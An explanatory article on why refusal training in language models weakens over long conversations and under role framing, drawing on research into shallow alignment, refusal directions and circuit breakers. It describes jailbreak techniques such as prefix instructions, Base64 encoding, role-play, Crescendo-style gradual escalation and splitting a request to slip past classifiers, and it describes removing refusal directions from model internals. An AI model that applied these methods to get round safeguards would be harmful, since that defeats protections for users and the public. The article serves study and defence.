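# Why refusal training in large language models can fail over long conversations and under role framing

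## How refusal is trained and what a chat model sees

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Through refusal training, developers teach them to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as making a weapon. This training works well when a harmful request arrives on its own and in plain words, but less well when the same request comes at the end of a long conversation or when the user asks the model to answer as a character in a story. Understanding why requires knowing how developers train models to refuse and what text a model receives each time it replies.

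### From predicting text to declining requests

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers use a very large collection of text to adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text.

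Before chat training, a language model continues documents and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, at this stage. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplies George W. Bush's name and then moves on to Florida politics, gambling law and the calendar. Such a model does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline some of them.

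Developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant by further training, starting with supervised fine-tuning. They write or generate example conversations with good replies and train the model to imitate those replies, using the same next-token method as in pretraining. To teach refusal, they include harmful requests with a polite refusal as the target reply. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each target token. If the target begins "I can't help with that" and the model gives "can't" a probability of 0.1 after "I", that token adds about 2.3 to the loss. Once the probability has risen to 0.9, it adds about 0.1. As Lambert explains, developers count the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. In a conversation of several turns, they count either every assistant reply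 or just the last one.

How hard to push on refusals is a matter of balance. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the objective as a weighted sum:

$$L = \alpha \, L_{\text{refuse}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{answer}}$$

$L_{\text{refuse}}$ is the loss on refusing harmful requests, $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the loss on answering harmless ones, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the priority between them. A high $\alpha$ makes the model safer but somewhat less useful, partly because it also declines harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

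Teaching a model to refuse takes surprisingly few examples. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which cites Bianchi and colleagues (2023), a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The 95% is a share of prompts, not of conversations.

Reinforcement learning follows. Here the model writes replies of its own, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. In the classic version the score comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. If it gives the chosen reply a score of $r_c$ and the rejected reply a score of $r_r$, its estimate of the probability that people prefer the chosen one is

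$$\sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

so a lead of 2 points means a probability of about 88%. Where people consistently prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, refusals earn the higher scores and the chat model moves towards them. Developers commonly subtract a penalty when the model strays too far from the one they started with, so this stage reshapes an existing text predictor and does not build a new one.

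Human comparisons take a lot of labour to collect, so developers have shifted part of the scoring to written rules. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes one such method. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company also taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about that text before answering.

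Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, then changed what the score measures. Each reply gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, $h \cdot s$. A detailed harmful answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$ gets a reward of 0. A courteous refusal that points to safe alternatives might have $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.6. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. The older training had taught models to make a yes-or-no judgement about the request, and that judgement could depend on the wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered one request but flatly refused a slightly more suspicious phrasing that sought the same information.

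### What the model reads

A chat model receives the conversation as a single document, rather than remembering earlier messages as a person would. Formatting code called the chat template joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens and marks where each message starts and ends and which role it belongs to. The "system" role holds instructions from the company or developer, which the user normally does not see. The "user" role holds the person's messages, and the "assistant" role holds the model's replies.

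OpenAI's *Conversation state* uses a knock-knock joke to explain this to developers. The full joke takes three turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Suppose a system message asks the model to be friendly. The user says "Knock knock" and the model replies "Who's there?", the user says "Orange" and the model replies "Orange who?", and then the user delivers the punchline. The model now reads a start marker labeled "system", the instruction, and an end marker, then a start marker labeled "user", the words "Knock knock", and an end marker, and so on through all five messages of the joke so far. The text ends with a start marker labeled "assistant", and the model continues from there, token by token, until it produces an end marker.

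The markers are special tokens that do not appear in the text used for pretraining. According to *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), this avoids a problem with an older format, which used ordinary words like "human" and "assistant" as labels that a model could confuse with the same words elsewhere in the text. Each model family has its own markers, and some lack a role that others have. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested three small open models. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 ran with a system message asking for safe and honest answers, but Gemma 2 ran without one because its template has no place for it. If Gemma refuses less often than the other two in such a test, the missing instruction may be part of the reason.

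Between turns the model keeps nothing. OpenAI's guide calls each request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise has developers send the full conversation every time. In a notation close to the one that Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, use for attacks on chat models,

$$r_t = M(H_{t-1},\, p_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reply in turn $t$, $M$ is the model, $p_t$ is the new user message and $H_{t-1}$ is the history, meaning all the earlier messages and replies. Afterwards the software adds the new message and reply to the history, which becomes $H_t$. In the joke, $H_2$ holds the two finished turns and $p_3$ is the punchline. The weights inside $M$ stay the same throughout the chat, so anything that turn 1 does to turn 30 it does through the text in $H$. The usual word for everything the model reads before it writes a reply, including the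 system message, is the context.

Some services now store the transcript for the developer, but this does not give the model a memory of the chat. OpenAI still bills every earlier token in a stored conversation as input. According to Anthropic's documentation, the earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, since a developer can write them. The model has no private record of the chat to check them against.

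The model computes a vector, a long list of numbers called a hidden state, for each token at each of its layers. Each layer updates these vectors using information from earlier tokens, so the last token's vector can carry information from the whole transcript. The model uses that vector in the final layer to compute the probabilities for the next token. Whether a reply opens with "Sure" or "Sorry" therefore depends on the hidden states where the reply begins. Researchers can read these states directly in open models and have found a refusal direction in them. A larger component along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse.

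### Refusals that do not come from the model

A user who gets no answer cannot always tell what stopped it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals that the model writes as ordinary text from cases where a classifier interrupts the reply or a validation check rejects the input. These classifiers are filters outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes them as smaller automated AI systems that detect when someone asks Claude Fable 5 for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output, but they also block a good deal of legitimate biology work.

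Refusal training changes a model's weights but not its filters, so a test of the finished product reveals little about refusal training unless the tester can separate the two. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as separate layers. For trained refusals, it reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers can seldom separate the layers this clearly. When filters stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering benchmark questions, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis included those substitute answers in its scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure.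 These benchmarks measured ability, but a safety test through the same product would also mix answers from the two models.

Refusal behaviour also depends on the system message. In its September 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system message improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A developer who calls the model without those instructions gets somewhat different behaviour from the same weights.

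### Jailbreaks and how tests count them

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a bookshop's chat model might be trained never to reveal the culprit in a certain detective novel, so it refuses customers who ask outright. A single-turn jailbreak makes the whole attempt in one message, while a multi-turn jailbreak spreads it over several. The customer might chat about the characters, then the clues, then who had no alibi, and no single message has to look like a request for the ending. Gradual escalation means moving towards the forbidden answer in small steps like these. Role framing means asking the model to answer as a character, or inside a story, simulation or professional scenario, as when the customer has the model play the detective in the final chapter. Role framing can work within a single message,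 and people can also combine it with gradual escalation.

To measure how often such attempts succeed, researchers take a list of harmful goals and pursue each in conversation with the model. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether a reply counts as harmful compliance. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which the judge counts at least one reply as harmful compliance. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use 159 harmful behaviours from a standard collection called HarmBench, so 40 successes would give a rate of about 25%. They score the replies with three judges, and the choice of judge changes the results substantially.

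A model that refuses nearly every time can still have a high attack success rate, because the rate counts goals and a test may allow many attempts at each. If a tester runs ten conversations for each of 100 goals and succeeds exactly once on 30 of them, the attack success rate is 30%, although only 3% of the conversations succeeded.

Developers now report single-turn and multi-turn results separately, and a model can do worse on one without doing worse on the other. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, over several turns. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol "including across longer trajectories", which suggests that resistance to a single message does not guarantee resistance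 over a longer interaction.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 still gave harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests at high rates. The security company NeuralTrust, summarising Anthropic's safety report, lists greater susceptibility to requests framed as fiction or role-play among the model's remaining weaknesses. This is a vendor's second-hand account, but it describes the pattern that needs explaining. The weights do not change between the plain request and the disguised one, and the information requested may be exactly the same. Chance plays some part, since software draws each token from a set of probabilities and a model may answer on the second try what it refused on the first. But chance would not make a model answer more often in long conversations and fictional scenes than when asked plainly. Something in the surrounding text leads the model to answer a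 request it has learned to decline.

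## What refusal training leaves uncovered

Refusal training comes late in a model's development and uses far less data than pretraining. It leaves gaps that a single well-chosen message, a long conversation, or role framing can exploit. Some gaps come from what the training rewards and which situations it covers. Others are visible only in the model's next-token probabilities and hidden states.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

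The best-known explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), published when GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were new. *Jailbroken* proposes two reasons why a safety-trained model might still comply with a harmful request. One is what the paper calls competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict.

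A customer might tell the bookshop's model, which must not reveal the culprit in a detective novel, to begin its answer with "The culprit is". Training has rewarded the model for following harmless instructions about wording, so it may well comply. A name is then by far the most likely continuation, because hardly any text follows those words with an apology. The refusal training is the only part of the model's training that makes stopping more likely.

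Wei and colleagues called the other reason mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. If the bookshop's developers taught the refusal using only questions in plain English, the model might understand and answer a question in Welsh or in a simple code, because its training never connected questions of that form with refusing.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests and labelled the replies by hand. The requests came from the developers' red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one request (3%) and Claude v1.3 answered none. When an added instruction made the model open its reply with an agreeable phrase, GPT-4 answered 22%. It answered 6% when a bare greeting replaced the phrase, so most of the effect came from the wording of the phrase,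 not from adding an instruction. Claude refused every time in both versions. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests and Claude answered 38%. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model. On a larger set of 317 requests, at least one of the three strongest methods worked for 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

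Claude refused every role-play jailbreak in the test, probably because Anthropic had trained it against that kind of attack. But it also refused a harmless question in the same role-play framing, and it remained vulnerable to the other methods.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models alone would not solve the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand Base64, while GPT-4 could read it and so had an additional weakness. Competing objectives would also persist, because developers penalise a model for straying far from its pretrained behaviour while teaching it to refuse. This argument concerns only size, and developers can also extend the safety training. GPT-6 Astra's much higher refusal rate in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests suggests that developers can make real progress, at least on the attacks they test.

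The two causes are still a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers still do not understand well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation. This support comes from attacks that combine several techniques, on the theory that a model can resist each technique alone but fail when they are combined.

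The two causes are also hard to tell apart. A request inside a story comes with instructions to stay in the story, which compete with refusing, but it may also be unlike anything in the safety data. The same is true of a request at the end of a long, friendly conversation. To learn more, researchers have had to look at what the training changes inside a model.

### Shallow alignment

In the bookshop example, the outcome depends on the first few words of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that this is generally true of two small models of the time, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Each has a public base version, which has had only pretraining, and a public chat version, which has also had safety training, so comparing the two shows what the later training changed.

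The researchers took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They gave both versions of a model the instruction and the beginning of that answer, then compared the probabilities the two assigned to the next token. They repeated this at each position in the answer. Their measure of the difference was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

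where $p(v)$ is the chat version's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the base version's. The divergence is zero when the two agree completely. As a toy case, suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of a reply. The chat version gives "Sorry" 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05, while the base version gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence is about 2.0. If the two versions later give a pair of tokens 0.85 and 0.15 against 0.90 and 0.10, it is only about 0.01.

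In the real models, the divergence was also high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer had begun, the chat version continued it much as the base version would have. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment, where "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

The opening words matter so much partly because a model that begins a refusal usually continues it. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the figure to 2.1%, and the same opening reduced the figure for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model had any safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining usually goes on declining. A developer can therefore get most of the visible benefit of refusal training by making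 such openings likely, and the chat version of Llama 2 did open with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

This weakness is hard to see in ordinary tests. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9, the product is 0.0009 and the model looks very safe. The high probability of the rest becomes apparent only if something gets the model past the first token.

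Training does little to reduce that second number. People who write example replies do not start giving harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own replies, and once these reliably open with a refusal, harmful continuations almost never appear and so are not penalised. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains the same tendency mathematically. The base model already predicts the later words of a refusal well once it has seen the opening, so those words have little effect on the weights, and the model learns mostly from the early tokens.

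Qi and colleagues also tested whether deeper training would help. They trained Llama 2's chat version further on 256 examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer, along with harmless examples to preserve its usefulness. When testers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases and the retrained model in 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. The improvement was smaller against an attack that adds a computer-optimised string to the request, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of instructions, so shallowness explains this failure much less well.

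It is less certain how well this describes the models of 2026. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still calls current safety alignment shallow, but it bases this on the 2024 work. Its own method has a model write a short assessment of the request and then a decision before it replies. With this method, the difference between the trained and untrained versions spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. Reasoning models also write a lot before they answer, so measurements from two 7B models that answered immediately may not apply to them.

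For models that do fit the description, earlier text in a conversation can make refusal less likely. Each reply starts afresh after the assistant marker, and the context determines how likely it is to open with a refusal. If the earlier text makes some other opening natural, such as a character's next line or the next item in a list, the few tokens on which the refusal depends become less likely.

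### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the source of refusals in the hidden states of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the template tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

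$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one vector for each layer and token position. The researchers tested these vectors on separate instructions and kept the one that changed refusals most effectively with little other effect on the model. This vector points along the refusal direction.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works. Let the mean state be $(4, 5)$ on harmful requests and $(1, 1)$ on harmless ones. Their difference is $\mathbf{r} = (3, 4)$, and dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8)$. We find how far a state $\mathbf{x}$ extends along this direction by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The harmful mean scores $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6.4$ and the harmless mean scores 1.4. A new request with the state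 $(2, 3)$ scores 3.6, slightly closer to the harmless score.

Removing the direction means subtracting that component:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

For $(2, 3)$ this gives $(2, 3) - 3.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.16, 0.12)$, which scores zero. The part of the state at right angles to the direction does not change. Adding the direction means adding $\mathbf{r}$ itself, which moves the harmless mean $(1, 1)$ to the harmful mean $(4, 5)$.

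The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token, refusals dropped sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction barely changed most other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.9 to 79.8. However, the models' scores on a test of truthfulness fell consistently.

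These experiments require access to the model's internals, which chat users don't have, but text can lower the same signal. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues examined one computer-optimised string that made the model comply when added after a harmful request. The string reduced the component along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while a random string of the same length had little effect. The parts of the network that contributed most to the refusal signal shifted from the request to the string as their main source of information. This result covers only one string and one small model, but it shows that surrounding text can weaken refusal without changing the request itself.

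The refusal direction does not seem to depend on one network design. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared transformers, the usual design for language models, with Falcon-Mamba, which passes information along the text differently. They converted a transformer's refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba's coordinates and removed it there. Falcon-Mamba then answered requests it would otherwise have refused, while removing a random direction had much less effect.

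### Several directions

Later work has revised the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in which any mixture of the basis vectors with non-negative weights also controls refusal. They also found independent directions, meaning that removing one did not change the model's use of the others. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these together weakened refusal more than removing one, and removing four or more weakened it more than removing the averaged direction did. The researchers optimised all of these directions towards the same target replies, so the search may have missed other mechanisms.

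*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, including declining to help with crimes and asking for missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar pattern. Adding a direction taken from "I don't know" refusals led a model to cite a lack of knowledge, while adding a safety direction led it to talk about safety.

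Removing directions separates the kinds of refusal better. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) likewise found two refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B, about 75 degrees apart, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself. Removing either direction mainly reduced the corresponding kind of refusal.

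The single refusal direction identified in 2024 is still a useful but incomplete approximation for requests that are actually harmful. A context that weakens refusal may do so in more than one way. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies that build the leading closed models can check it on those models.

### Registering harm without refusing

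Arditi and colleagues said they did not know what the direction they had found represented. It might represent refusal itself, or it might represent "harm" or "danger", which then leads to refusal. Gemma's answer about yoga is consistent with both explanations. Adding the vector may have changed how the model assessed yoga, or it may have produced a refusal that the model then justified with a typical reason.

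In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished how Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. They compared the hidden state at the last token of the user's request with the state at the last template token before the reply. At the end of the request, states grouped by whether the request was harmful, so the state for a harmful request that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last template token, states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the state for the same request resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered.

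Zhao and colleagues could therefore extract a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the two differ in meaning. To test for a difference, the researchers described a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not, which suggests that the refusal direction left its assessment of harm unchanged.

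A reader of the researchers' LessWrong post reasonably objected that answering "No" is not refusing, so a direction that produces "No" here may not represent refusal at all. The researchers replied that they named the direction for its effect, which is to bring out words of refusal, and that this effect may be shallower than a real decision to decline. Their explanation fits well with shallow alignment, where training mostly affects how a response opens.

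The separation between the harm and refusal signals helps explain how a jailbreak can work on a request whose harm is obvious. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended this work to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in *HARC*. They found that persona framing weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, rewording the request weakened the harm signal, and hiding the request in computer code weakened both. The models did not always detect the harm in a request, and they could still comply when they did.

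Chua and colleagues also looked at the first 32 tokens of the replies. The harm signal appeared there even when it had been missing at the end of the prompt, most strongly for persona framing and rewording, yet the model kept writing. This is consistent with shallow alignment, since few training examples teach a model to stop partway through an answer. When they trained the models to link the two signals in both the prompt and the reply, the average attack success rate fell to less than a quarter of its earlier value in both models, which suggests that the lack of this link contributed to the problem.

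"Registering harm" here means only that a model's hidden states resemble those it has on harmful requests, and that changing them changes its answers about harm. Some of this seems to come from pretraining. The exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that, in the open model Olmo, harm-related directions from late in pretraining have a modest effect when added to the finished chat model, while directions from after chat training have a much stronger one. A model may therefore learn much of what counts as harmful from ordinary text, and refusal training then has to connect that knowledge to refusing.

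### Conversations in the safety data

Whether this connection holds late in a conversation depends partly on how many conversations the safety data contains. There appears to be no public figure for the share of multi-turn dialogues in any leading model's safety training. Wei and colleagues took half of their 32 requests from an Anthropic red-teaming collection, and they note in a footnote that it consisted of dialogue transcripts, which they had to adapt into stand-alone requests. So at least one developer had hostile conversations to learn from by 2023, but this doesn't show what share of the safety training consisted of such conversations.

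The effect of refusal training also depends on where in the dialogues the refusals occur. If the harmful request always comes in the first turn, the model isn't trained to refuse after twenty friendly turns. The model also learns nothing from a refusal in the middle of a dialogue if developers compute the loss only on the last reply.

Covering conversations is also much harder than covering single messages. With ten kinds of message, there are ten possible openings but 100,000 possible sequences of five. A model does not need to see every sequence, but it has to generalise much further from its examples than it does for single messages. Training on more multi-turn data is an obvious remedy, though Wei and colleagues listed the effectiveness of multi-round jailbreaks as an open question in 2023.

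Research on models' internals has a similar gap. Arditi and colleagues used single instructions to compute their refusal direction, and Qi and colleagues did the same to measure the depth of alignment. Their results describe how a model refuses at the start of a chat. By the thirtieth turn, the hidden states before the reply also carry information from the earlier turns.

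## Gradual escalation

Most refusal training uses harmful requests stated all at once. In gradual escalation, the user either never states the whole request or states it only after several easier ones.

Suppose the bookshop screens its customers' messages with a scorer that rates each one from 0 (harmless) to 1 (certainly an attempt to learn the culprit's name) and blocks anything above 0.5. One customer asks who did it, and the scorer blocks the message with a score of 0.8. Another customer asks which characters were in the house that night (0.15), which of them lied to the police (0.25), which of the liars had no alibi (0.35) and whether that person could have reached the weapon (0.40). All four questions pass, and the answers together tell the customer who the culprit is.

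Simple repairs to the scorer don't work well. A threshold of 0.3 would stop the third question, but it would also stop many innocent questions about the plot. Adding up the scores gives 1.15 for the four questions, which is well over the limit, but a customer who asks eight dull questions worth 0.1 each would also be over it. The scorer has to work out what the messages amount to together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) expresses this condition as

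$$\bigcup_{i \in I} c_i \models h$$

where $c_i$ is the content of message $i$, $I$ is some subset of the messages, $h$ is a harmful intent and $\models$ means "entails". In the bookshop, $I$ contains all four questions and no smaller set is enough. The same paper points out that nobody can list every harmful intent in advance, so a monitor can't simply check a conversation against a list.

Researchers can produce such sequences in bulk. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into three to nine steps, six on average. To check that the steps looked harmless, the researchers ran three safety classifiers on each step without including the overall task or the neighbouring steps.

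Unlike the bookshop's scorer, a chat model has the whole conversation in its context, but it may still fail to refuse. According to *MT-JailBench*, many safety mechanisms are most reliable when the harmful intent is explicit and appears in a single turn.

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) measured how ordinary the user's messages in an escalation can look. Their detector, originally built for single prompts, pairs a message with an agreeable reply and computes the gradient, which indicates how training on that pair would change the model's weights. It then compares this gradient with the average for known harmful requests. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 2,000 real chats and 149 successful automated escalations, which had a median of three user messages. They gave each conversation the score of its highest-scoring message.

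When the detector compared a random escalation with a random ordinary chat, it ranked the escalation as more harmful about 50% of the time, the level of chance. For jailbreak conversations written by people, the figure was 81%. When the detector scored up to three consecutive messages together, the figure for escalations fell to about 31%, so it usually ranked them as less harmful than ordinary chats. On Qwen2.5 7B, the detector was close to chance even for the human-written jailbreaks, so this finding may not hold for other models.

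### Whether the earlier steps matter

The best-known version of gradual escalation is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attacker starts with a harmless question about the topic and moves towards the goal by building on the model's own replies. The method worked on the major chat systems of the time.

They also tested what happens when some of the steps are missing, using Llama 2 70B and a mild goal, a paragraph containing a swear word. They measured compliance by the probability that the reply would open with "Sure", because this model's refusals usually open with "I". The second of three requests had a 36.2% chance of success on its own and a 99.99% chance after the first. The third had a 17.3% chance after the second alone and a 99.9% chance after the first two.

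When Russinovich and colleagues reworded the third request to name the swear word instead of referring back to it, the chance fell below 1%, even with both earlier steps in place. We would expect this from the toy scorer, since the reworded message states openly what the original left to the context. However, the result comes from only one sequence on one older model, and the opening word of a reply is an imperfect guide to the rest.

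In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) ran a much larger test of the same question. They had GPT-5 write 1,500 escalations of five messages each, then sent the final message to seven models, once on its own and once after the other four. The table gives the percentage of replies they counted as successful jailbreaks.

| Model | Illegal activities, alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, alone | Offensive content, with history |
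|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7 | 33.5 | 88.0 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9 | 43.9 | 78.8 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6 | 24.1 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8 | 14.4 | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The earlier messages made a large difference for GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on illegal activities and almost none for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On offensive content, they made GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini comply less often. The final messages already gave an innocent-sounding reason for asking, so the "alone" columns don't show how the models respond to a blunt request. The tests also reached the models through their companies' interfaces, so filters rather than refusal training may have caused some of the resistance.

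An earlier harmless turn is not enough by itself to weaken refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models in August 2026 with requests for a negative verdict on some type of real institution. All nine complied less often when they had first answered a neutral factual question about the same type of institution, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. Models may respond differently to requests for dangerous instructions than to these requests for contentious opinions, but *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports a similar result for harmful prompts. A detector of the model's refusal signal responded to 93.0% of the prompts when they came alone and 89.5% when a harmless, related exchange came first.

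These results suggest that the earlier turns have to achieve part of the user's goal, or at least lead towards it, and that friendly conversation about the same subject weakens refusals much less.

### Circuit breakers

Some of the best evidence on how escalation affects a model's hidden states comes from circuit breakers, a defence that escalation defeated. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed them, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, to stop a model from producing harmful text however the user asks for it. Ordinary refusal training teaches the model to start its reply with a refusal, whereas circuit breakers change the hidden states that the model computes while it writes harmful content.

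The method starts with two copies of a chat model, one frozen and one in training. Both process the same harmful text. If $\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$ are their hidden states, the training minimises

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}})\bigr)$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two states. Suppose the frozen copy's state is $(3, 4)$. The new copy begins with the same state, so the loss is 1. If training moves it to $(4, -3)$, the product $3 \times 4 + 4 \times (-3)$ is zero and so is the loss. A second loss keeps the two copies' states close together on harmless text. When a circuit breaker works, the model can no longer continue the harmful answer and may produce gibberish instead.

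For Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests from the training examples and kept only the harmful replies. They wanted the circuit breaker to respond to what the model was writing, and they argued that the hidden states behind a harmful output do not depend on the attack that produced it. If this were true, the number of turns the user took to get that output wouldn't matter.

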